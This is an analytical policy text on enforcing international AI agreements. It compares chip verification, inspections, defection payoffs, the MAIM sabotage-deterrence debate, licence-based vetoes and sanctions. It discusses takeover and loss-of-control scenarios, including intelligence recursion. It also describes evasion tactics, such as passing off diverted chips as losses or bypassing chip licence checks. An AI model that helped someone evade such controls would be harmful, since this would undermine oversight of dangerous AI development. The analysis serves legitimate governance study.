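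Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for the people and places a secret project would need. Agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, unexplained new buildings, factories that a state might have converted into data centres, and possible front companies. They cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, as an example of intelligence finding an undeclared nuclear facility. Israel bombed the site before international inspectors could visit it, so the case also shows that discovery may lead directly to force.

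*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. States could introduce these with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Freeing 100,000 chips by hand would involve many technicians, any of whom might report it, but a class break might need only a small, carefully chosen team.

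Several imperfect methods can together make discovery likely. If inspections had a 78 per cent chance of exposing a project and intelligence had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (0.22 × 0.70), or about 85 per cent. A good informant could raise the chance further by telling inspectors which chips to examine.

Secret intelligence is harder to use as proof, because a government that is sure of a violation may be unwilling to reveal how it found out, and other states may suspect it of inventing the charge. Inspectors can turn this intelligence into evidence that everyone can check, if the accused state lets them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and Shavit makes the same point by comparison with financial audits.

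### Missing chips

A state might instead claim that it has lost some chips and move them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Inspectors who asked to see a random sample of the state's chips would find that some were missing, but they would not learn whether those chips had failed, been stolen or gone to a government project.

A state can pass off diverted chips as lost only if chips go missing often enough for the extra losses to seem ordinary. Suppose owners normally lose between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of their chips each year. A state that had 100,000 chips and lost 500 could divert another 500, report all 1,000 as lost, and stay within the usual range. If normal losses were 0.01 per cent, the state would expect to lose ten chips, and a claim to have lost 510 would be hard to believe.

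Better record-keeping can make a state's excuses for missing chips less plausible. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a state could not describe working chips as scrap. Location checks would show roughly when and where a chip disappeared.

They would also refuse to renew the operating licences of missing chips, which would not harm an honest owner, who no longer has the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly provides for remotely deactivating chips whose compliance nobody can verify. If the chips are still accessible, their owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Such measures let other states act when they are unsure whether an owner has complied, without first proving guilt.

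For missing chips, however, the system again relies on denial. Tamper evidence is useless if inspectors cannot find the chips to examine them, and the strength of the licence check determines whether the chips keep running.

### Return to the race as a penalty

Detection deters only if something unpleasant follows. The mildest response Aarne and Petrie consider is for other states to stop complying as well. In their model, two rival blocs have agreed to restrain AI development, and either can defect by secretly violating the agreement. Once the other bloc detects the violation, it defects too, and both race for a decisive advantage in AI.

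The model has four terms:

- *U(C)* is the value of the agreement to each bloc, with the balance of power intact and the main risks of AI under control. The model sets it at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 2 means that a bloc values victory twice as much as the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war, catastrophic misuse or loss of control over AI.
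- *P(W|D)* is the chance that a bloc wins if it defects first and no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Compliance is then stable if

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

The left side is what a bloc can expect from defecting first, and the right side is what it gets by complying. In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set *U(W)* at 1.5 and *P(doom)* at 0.1. Compliance is then stable if *P(W|D)* is less than 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Defecting is worthwhile only if a bloc believes it would then have almost a three-in-four chance of victory.

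Faster detection helps by keeping down *P(W|D)*, the cheating bloc's chance of winning the race. If the rival notices at once, two equal blocs start the race together and each has about a 50 per cent chance of winning. A long period of undetected cheating could make the cheating bloc's chance much higher. Aarne and Petrie think chip-based verification could plausibly work fast enough to keep *P(W|D)* below 0.74.

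The threshold changes considerably with the other two numbers.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Compliance is stable if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

By the inequality, defection is never worthwhile if *P(doom)* is above 1 − 1/*U(W)*, even for a bloc certain to win any race that does not end in catastrophe. This threshold is 0.33 when *U(W)* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives the threshold as 1/*U(W)*, which would be 0.67, but this appears to be an error.

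Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for *U(W)* as a compromise. States that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while states content with their present position would put it near 1. For *P(doom)*, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that the survey probably left out lesser disasters such as a war over AI.

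A government deciding whether to cheat, though, would use its own estimate of *P(doom)*. If it were confident that it could control its own AI systems, it might put *P(doom)* at 0.02. With *U(W)* at 2, it would then defect if its chance of winning exceeded about 0.51, so almost any head start would be enough.

The model may also explain why a leading state might refuse to join. If the leading bloc has an 80 per cent chance of winning and *U(W)* is 1.5, the agreement is worth more to it than racing only if *P(doom)* is above about 0.17. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the other bloc could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

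### Adding an outside penalty

When the return to the race is not enough, states could threaten a further penalty, such as sanctions. Suppose *U(W)* is 2, *P(doom)* is 0.1 and *P(W|D)* is 0.7. Defecting is then worth

2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26

Compliance is worth 1, so the expected outside penalty, *qS*, has to exceed 0.26. If there is a 50 per cent chance that other states detect the breach, identify the violator and act, the penalty itself has to exceed 0.52, which is over half the difference in value between a working agreement and a catastrophe. If detection is 78 per cent likely and other states then act half the time, *q* is 0.39 and the penalty has to exceed about 0.67.

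Penalties also have to be imposed early, because other states may be unable to punish a state that has won a decisive technological advantage. If they could punish only violators that lost the race, the penalty would apply in 27 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.3) and would have to exceed 0.96 to deter. An early penalty could be much smaller and still deter, because it would also apply to the eventual winner.

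An early penalty may also slow the violator's AI project and reduce its chance of winning. In this example, lowering *P(W|D)* from 0.7 to below 0.56 would make defection unprofitable even if the penalty did no other harm. Cutting off the supply of new chips might do this if the violator still needed them.

### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare verification-based and ruleset-based agreements. A ruleset is harder to leave, but if one state secretly learns to bypass the ruleset on its chips, its rival's chips remain restricted. The rival may need a long time to develop its own method, and the first state can build a lead in the meantime.

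Under a verification-based agreement, the rival's chips have no such restrictions, so the rival can respond as soon as it detects the violation. *P(W|D)* should therefore stay closer to 0.5. If *U(W)* is 1.5 and *P(doom)* is 0.1, a 55 per cent chance of winning makes defection worth 0.74. If secretly breaking a ruleset gave an 80 per cent chance of winning, defection would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable.

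This comparison assumes that the state already has a working method. Before it has one, it must decide whether a search that may fail is worth undertaking. If the search has a 20 per cent chance of success and failure leaves the agreement intact, the expected gain in this example is only 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016. A fairly small expected penalty for conducting the search could cancel that gain. Strong hardening can thus make a ruleset stable even though a successful break would be very rewarding. The danger is greatest when a state believes that there is a class break that would take little effort.

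A different weakness of verification-based agreements is that one violation could set off a very rapid race. Both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, which they could immediately use for whatever the agreement prohibited. Aarne and Petrie point out that this may make a violation less likely, because both sides have more reason to avoid a more dangerous race. If *P(doom)* rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold for *P(W|D)* would rise from 0.74 to 0.95.

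They tentatively favour verification-based agreements, provided these address the risks that led states to negotiate. They make an exception for violations that could bring victory or catastrophe before anyone could respond. If monitoring is almost immediate, such a violation would have to succeed within hours, which they did not consider very plausible in 2025. If it became plausible, threatening to respond would be of little use, and chips that blocked the computation would be much safer.

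### How much the model's assumptions matter

The least realistic assumption is that a state would consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. Let *U(L)* be the value of losing the race without a catastrophe. Defection is then worth

(1 − *P(doom)*) × [*P(W|D)* × *U(W)* + (1 − *P(W|D)*) × *U(L)*]

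If *U(L)* is 0.5 and the other values are those of the main example, the threshold for *P(W|D)* falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a state that can tolerate defeat has less reason to avoid the race. But if defeat is separated from catastrophe by keeping defeat at 0 and lowering catastrophe to −1, the threshold rises to 0.81. The result depends on how a government values all four outcomes, which no rival can observe directly.

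The stability condition also assumes that each bloc expects the other to comply. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. The table extends their main example, with *P(W|D)* at 0.7. Each number is the expected value to the bloc making the choice. If both blocs defect at once, each has an even chance of winning, provided the race avoids catastrophe.

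| | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc complies | 1 | 0.405 |
| Bloc defects | 0.945 | 0.675 |

If the bloc is certain that its rival will comply, it does better by complying too, but only by 0.055. If the rival defects, complying leaves the bloc 0.27 worse off than defecting. The bloc should therefore defect if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival will defect. The agreement could collapse through suspicion even though neither side wanted to break it.

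Faster detection makes the agreement much more robust. If it reduced *P(W|D)* to 0.55, the bloc could tolerate up to a 79 per cent chance of its rival defecting. Inspections are therefore valuable even when they find nothing, because they reassure each side about the other and limit its losses if it is wrong.

The model also leaves out ways to reduce the danger of the race. In reality, a bloc with a large lead could slow down and spend more on safety, giving up some of its advantage to lower *P(doom)*. Defection would then be more attractive than the formula implies, especially to a bloc that expected to get far ahead before anyone noticed.

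Finally, the agreement in the model collapses after any detected violation. Real violations would range from refusing one inspection to training a prohibited model in a secret data centre. Returning to the race over a refused inspection would punish both sides heavily for a minor offence, so a state might doubt that its rival would do it. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement could survive a violation if it had not given the violator too large a lead. But after discovering one secret data centre, other states would wonder how many more there were, and the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time to regain their trust.

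## The case for threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Penalties imposed after a state has won a decisive lead in AI may come too late, so some strategists would threaten the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to achieving it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

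MAIM does not depend on governed chips, but these chips could supply information that states need before they sabotage a rival's AI project. Sabotage is also one possible response to a state that removes the controls from its chips.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. The state might also lose control of the system, endangering everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises would not remove this fear. Russia, for example, would take little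 comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Under the proposed escalation ladder, a state could start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually would give its rival a chance to back down at each step.

The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing this research. AI tools that assist human researchers would not cross the line. Recursion is dangerous because it could turn a short lead into an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be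 worth five years of ordinary progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves. They recommend making the situation less volatile by discussing red lines, building data centres away from cities, and not hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation.

Chip verification has a supporting role in this plan. States would at first watch each other through espionage, and the threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections. Chip location checks and AI-assisted data centre inspections could later supplement espionage, and Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss joint off-switches. Aarne and Petrie begin with verification and add threats to support it, whereas under MAIM the threats come first and give states a reason to accept verification. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments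 would build verification systems without such pressure.

### Denial and punishment in the same threat

Sabotage that stops an AI project is a form of denial, because the owner doesn't get the system it was trying to build. An attack on the owner's other assets is punishment. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the escalation ladder moves from denial to punishment when it reaches targets unrelated to AI. In the shorthand used for tampering, sabotage would lower *p*, the project's chance of success, while wider attacks would raise *S*, the loss from the penalty.

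Sabotage denies a rival its AI project only if a government decides to attack and accepts the risks, whereas a hardened chip resists its owner without anyone giving an order. For the threat to deter, the rival must believe both that the attack would work and that the government would launch it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore loses much of the credibility advantage that theorists usually attribute to denial.

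MAD had a firmer basis than MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear attack was unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to attribute, and that the victim could count on having enough weapons left to retaliate. They see little of this certainty in AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, because a state under MAIM acts before its rival succeeds and so does not need a force that can survive an attack. They add that deterrence does not require attribution, because a state that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never know who destroyed it.

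That answer works better for quiet sabotage than for the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that cannot tell sabotage from a technical fault will not recognize the warning, and if it suspects sabotage but does not know who is responsible, it will not know with whom to negotiate.

The threatened state can try to deter the saboteur too. Karl Mueller of RAND analyzes its options in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers. The state can harden, hide or duplicate its facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer transparency and shared technology so that rivals have less reason to attack. Covert sabotage is safer to carry out because the victim may not know whom to blame, which weakens the threat of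 retaliation. That uncertainty also makes MAIM's messages hard to interpret.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it. Developers monitor training runs closely and can restore a copy saved before any interference. Destroying hardware does more lasting damage, but different organisations may operate the chips in different places, and they could cut the power when they noticed an attack. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed development on both sides but never halted it, though he concedes that the sample is small.

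He also says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. A similar loss would hardly delay an AI developer. If training time depends only on the number of chips, destroying 11 per cent of them at the start would lengthen a 90-day run to about 101 days. Adding six months would require destroying two-thirds of the chips, and the owner would have to be unable to replace them.

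In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a judgment he reached with Mueller and Iskander Rehman that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

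Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more exposed than this. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. In September 2025 they described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and thought that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money away from the race. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later survey of the dispute, adds that a saboteur might plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the rival afraid to use it for military purposes.

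A delay may also be enough for the saboteur, because other states fear a large gap in capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Disrupting American development for six months would have closed that gap if Chinese development had continued. If the United States had responded with equally effective sabotage, the gap would have remained, and both countries would have spent the time attacking each other.

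### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and the results varied widely.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. The strike removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq then put far more effort into secretly enriching uranium. Inspectors learned the extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack made its leaders determined to start one. Defenders of the strike reply that it closed a route to the bomb and delayed Iraq. The dispute depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor, so no single estimate of the delay can settle it.

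Stuxnet disabled roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. US officials reportedly estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the machines and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, which suggests a much shorter delay.

Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor had the most lasting effect. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor or found another way to build a bomb. The strike alone may not explain this, because the programme seems to have depended on one site and North Korean help, and civil war later gave the government more urgent concerns.

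The American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025 damaged its enrichment plants, but early estimates of how long they delayed its nuclear program differed. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards claimed one to two years. The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about what remained, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

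The cases favour Abecassis on the limits of sabotage, although in Syria an attack ended a programme that had few alternatives. They also suggest that sabotage could endanger any agreement on chips, because a state whose declared data centre had just been attacked would have a strong reason to expel inspectors and move its remaining chips somewhere secret. But nuclear programmes are a poor guide to AI projects in other respects. A nuclear programme can recover years later and still produce a bomb, whereas rivals may overtake an AI developer that loses a year.

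### Why a state might race anyway

A threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state even if the sabotage would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that halts its AI development loses essentially as much as one whose rivals destroy its program. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their conclusion that both lead to "loss of the program". A state facing that choice may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

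The shorthand for tampering makes the point clearer if *V* and *C* now refer to a bid for superintelligence and *s* is the chance that sabotage stops it. If halting is worth 0 and the state suffers no other penalty, racing pays when

(1 − *s*)*V* − *C* > 0

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1, sabotage deters only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. With a 50 per cent chance, racing is still worth 4. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten a further loss of more than 8 whenever they sabotaged the project, which is nearly as much as the prize. Abecassis similarly thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks beyond AI, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

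Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the race. States could reserve the heaviest sabotage for the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, and so push a rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend resources on protection. If it rejected every demand for transparency and continued through several rounds of sabotage, others would at least learn how determined it was.

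Suppose the state in the example could instead develop AI more slowly, that its rivals would tolerate this, and that this option was worth 5. A 50 per cent chance of sabotage would then be enough to deter the state from racing, since racing at those odds is worth only 4. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection is therefore strongest when the threatened state must give up AI development altogether, and weaker when it has an acceptable alternative that it believes its rivals will tolerate.

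The critics also dispute how large *V* is. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test a disarming strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and other means of delivery. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone.

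If they are right, racing is less attractive, but rivals also have less reason to risk war to prevent it. But governments may disagree. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

### Seeing the red line in time

A state can sabotage a project before it succeeds only if it knows how far the project has advanced. Abecassis objects that fully automated research is a very late place to draw the line. By then the rival already has the systems it needs, and some people expect the remaining steps to take days or weeks. The line is also unclear, because AI tools speed up research a little more with each generation, and a model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they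 can improve it after training, so a foreign intelligence agency would find its capabilities even harder to judge.

Abecassis also says the plan for obtaining transparency is circular. States would threaten sabotage to gain access to a rival's projects, but they would need that access to know when the threat applied. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival granted access. He says this appears to be unprecedented, and warns that others would have to treat information obtained through such coercion with great care.

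In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles to watching a rival:

- **Indicators.** Counts of chips and data centres may miss advances in algorithms. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised US policymakers in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough could happen faster than an intelligence agency can recognise it.
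- **Dispersal.** Many laboratories, some with several sites, would all need watching.
- **Espionage.** Spying can itself cause a crisis, and agents sent to monitor a project can also steal its secrets.

An error in either direction could be disastrous. A missed warning might allow a rival to gain dominance, and a false alarm might start a war. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is about to cross the line, that an agency would notice 90 per cent of real attempts, and that it would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the threat is real is

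0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

About two in three alarms would be false. A state might reasonably wait for more evidence, but if it believed recursion took only days, it could feel it had no time to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. Repeated talks could clarify what each side would tolerate. They believe any race to superintelligence would carry the risk of misjudged attacks, and that MAIM's rules would reduce it.

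Ambiguity may restrain a rival, since it does not know how far it can safely go, but it does not help the other state decide whether an alarm is real. On this point, the case for MAIM depends less on vague red lines than on the transparency measures that are supposed to follow from them. The circularity Abecassis describes concerns how states would obtain those measures.

### The debate since late 2025

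Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Peter Wildeford, has since tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work. In his survey, he assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would act, and if it acted, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The product, about 25 per cent, is his estimate of the chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

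The 25 per cent figure appears too low for that outcome. Delaney counts the second step as fulfilled only if China's attacks delay American development by six months or more, so by his own numbers the chance of that much delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that sabotage works and the United States then gives way. All three inputs are personal judgments, so neither figure is precise, but the 17-point difference is large enough to matter for policy. It is the implied chance that China's sabotage works and the United States does not back down.

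Mazarr answered Hendrycks and Khoja with an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather intelligence on the other, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI infrastructure and wider society against attack. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a first strike to keep order.

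In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They would strengthen the AI ecosystem and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable to rivals, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden data centres. Governed chips are compatible with either approach, because hardening a chip against tampering by its owner is different from hardening a building against foreign attack. But hiding and dispersing chips would make them harder for inspectors to account for, so an agreement built on governed chips would fit poorly with that part of Mazarr's plan.

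### Finding the chips to sabotage

A declared data centre is an obvious target for sabotage. If a state openly left an agreement and kept using its registered sites, other states would know where the sites were and, from chip reports made before it left, roughly what they contained. Sabotage could then be a quick response, and the main questions would be whether it would work and what it would provoke.

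A secret cluster of tampered chips is much harder to threaten. Others must find it before they can disable it, so

*s* = *f* × *k*

where *f* is the chance of finding the cluster in time and *k* is the chance of disabling it once found. If intelligence agencies have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, as in the earlier example, *s* cannot exceed 30 per cent even if every attack succeeds. With *V* at 10 and *C* at 1, a secret bid would be worth at least 6. An open bid facing a 90 per cent chance of sabotage would be worth nothing.

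Electricity use might not reveal a cluster of 10,000 chips. At 1,200 watts each, the chips would draw 12 megawatts before cooling, which is as much as many ordinary industrial sites use. A cluster of 100,000 would draw 120 megawatts and be considerably more conspicuous. As with random inspection, the threat of sabotage is more convincing against a large project than a small one.

Sabotage threats therefore cannot replace the registry, the inspections or the hardening, all of which can raise *f*. Such threats also offer little protection against model theft, because a saboteur would have to destroy every copy of the stolen model.

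Other states might want to attack declared sites instead, so that the violator at least loses something. This punishment would destroy the facilities that inspectors could still monitor and leave the secret cluster intact.

### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, which are easier to observe. States would then deter the build-up of capacity for frontier AI and would not have to judge, at the last moment, whether a rival had automated its research. The idea of using force to uphold such limits is older than MAIM. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

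Earlier lines would suit an agreement based on chip records. Aarne and Petrie note that states could cap total computing power in data centres by tracking the chip supply chain, without special hardware on the chips. A factory is harder to hide than a training run, and a state that has not yet assembled a large cluster cannot suddenly start a recursion. Sabotage would also have longer to take effect. If a state needs two years to produce the chips and build a data centre, a six-month delay leaves time for further inspections and negotiation. The same delay during a recursion of a few months might only postpone a crisis.

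The limits would also restrict harmless uses, and Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A government would also find it harder to justify sabotage over a half-built factory than over an imminent superintelligence, so the threat might be easier to trigger but less believable.

Limits on hardware also become less effective as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could use its permitted chips to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms, and so get more capable AI from the same hardware. The cap would have to fall over time or apply to more than the number of chips. States would also have to decide what to do about existing chips, since a limit on production would not cover them.

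### A mutual veto

Governed chips could let states interrupt a rival's AI development without attacking anything. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each bloc a veto over the others, most simply through the chips' operating licences. If one bloc refused to renew the licences, much of another bloc's AI compute would stop. They call this "less explosive – both literally and figuratively" than MAIM.

The veto is meant to give a lagging state leverage, so that the leader agrees to slow down or share its technology. States are not expected to use it regularly. A narrower veto could cover only training runs that go beyond existing models, or much larger deployments of models already in use. This would leave ordinary computing alone, but the chips would have to detect which activities were new, which is technically harder than cutting off all activity.

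The veto is a form of denial and avoids several problems with sabotage. States can reverse it by issuing new licences, it need not kill anyone, and the target knows who refused to sign. It relies on the licence check, so states don't have to find and destroy a data centre. But it is slower than some attacks. If licences last 30 days, a chip licensed just before the refusal can keep running for about 30 days, which might be too long during a recursion.

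The leading state would give up a great deal by granting lagging states a veto, so Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Lagging states have reason to reject that offer, because by the time an unforeseen technology threatened them, they might be too far behind to bargain. They would do better to demand a veto while they still had military and economic leverage.

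States would also worry about abuse. A bloc could withhold licences during an unrelated trade dispute or at the start of a war, and its rival's hospitals and businesses might depend on the same chips. The rival could withhold licences in return, which would discourage casual abuse, but the two blocs might not depend on AI equally. Aarne and Petrie warn that a hidden flaw in the licence system could also let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways the agreement did not allow.

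Tampering would threaten the veto most directly. A bloc that had secretly disabled the licence check on its own chips could refuse to renew its rival's licences and keep its own chips running. Under MAIM, the rival could still try to sabotage the violator's data centres, whose vulnerability does not depend on the chips' security. Without the option of sabotage, a mutual veto would require both blocs to trust the hardware much more.

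## What supply cutoffs and sanctions would cost a violator

Governments that discovered tampering could respond with economic penalties instead of sabotage. They could stop selling chips to the violator, refuse to renew the licences on chips it already had, close foreign data centres to it, or restrict its banks and exports. None of this requires attacking anyone's territory. The violator's loss (*S* in the shorthand for tampering) depends on how much it gets from abroad while it complies and how quickly it could replace what it lost.

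### New chips and memory

The United States has the most control over advanced AI chips. American companies design most of them, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that US export rules also cover foreign chips that contain American components or were made with American tools or software. The leading chip factories are in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI processor, comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and from Micron in the United States.

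A supply cutoff weakens a violator gradually, because chips already delivered keep running. Suppose a state has 900,000 chips, each useful for three years, and buys 300,000 new ones a year, half of them from abroad. If imports stopped and nothing else changed, its stock would fall to 750,000 after one year and 450,000 after three. Its position relative to rivals would worsen faster if they were expanding their own stocks.

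The violator could turn to smugglers. In one case described by CNAS, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 AI chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The violator could also do more with weaker chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that Chinese developers still obtained restricted chips, and that better software let them train leading models on less powerful chips that the controls did not cover. Expiring licences would make smuggled chips less useful, except to a state that knew how to break the licences.

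A cutoff also needs other suppliers' support. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimated that US firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain $62 billion, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. The estimate covers all semiconductors, and few of these firms could replace Nvidia's best processors. Still, it suggests that an American cutoff without allied support would mostly change who supplied the violator. Allies that joined would also lose sales. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) found that South Korea's chip exports fell significantly after the US controls of October 2022, with the steepest decline in memory.

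### Tools, parts and servicing

American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the advanced machines that chip factories need. *From Reaction to Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that governments should concentrate on controlling these machines, along with repair parts, servicing and design software, because chip controls leak so much that they can at best raise China's costs in the short run.

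Refusing new machines would mainly affect factories the violator had yet to build or expand, so the loss might take years to appear. Withholding parts and engineers could reduce the output of existing factories sooner, depending on their stock of spare parts. The violator could stockpile before it cheated, strip some machines to repair others, or buy from its own toolmakers. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, even though its overall chip investment dipped slightly.

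Domestic machines may also depend on foreign suppliers. Pottinger wrote in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that China's leading toolmakers bought power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and other subsystems from American, European and Japanese firms. Governments could slow the production of Chinese machines by cutting off those parts.

### Licences on chips the violator already has

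If chips need a new licence every 30 days, refusing to renew a violator's licences would stop every chip whose licence check it had not bypassed within a month, including chips it bought years earlier. Whoever holds the signing keys controls this penalty, whether that is one government, a manufacturer or a group of states. Ansari considers the main objection political, since many importing states would not accept a foreign power's ability to switch off their chips.

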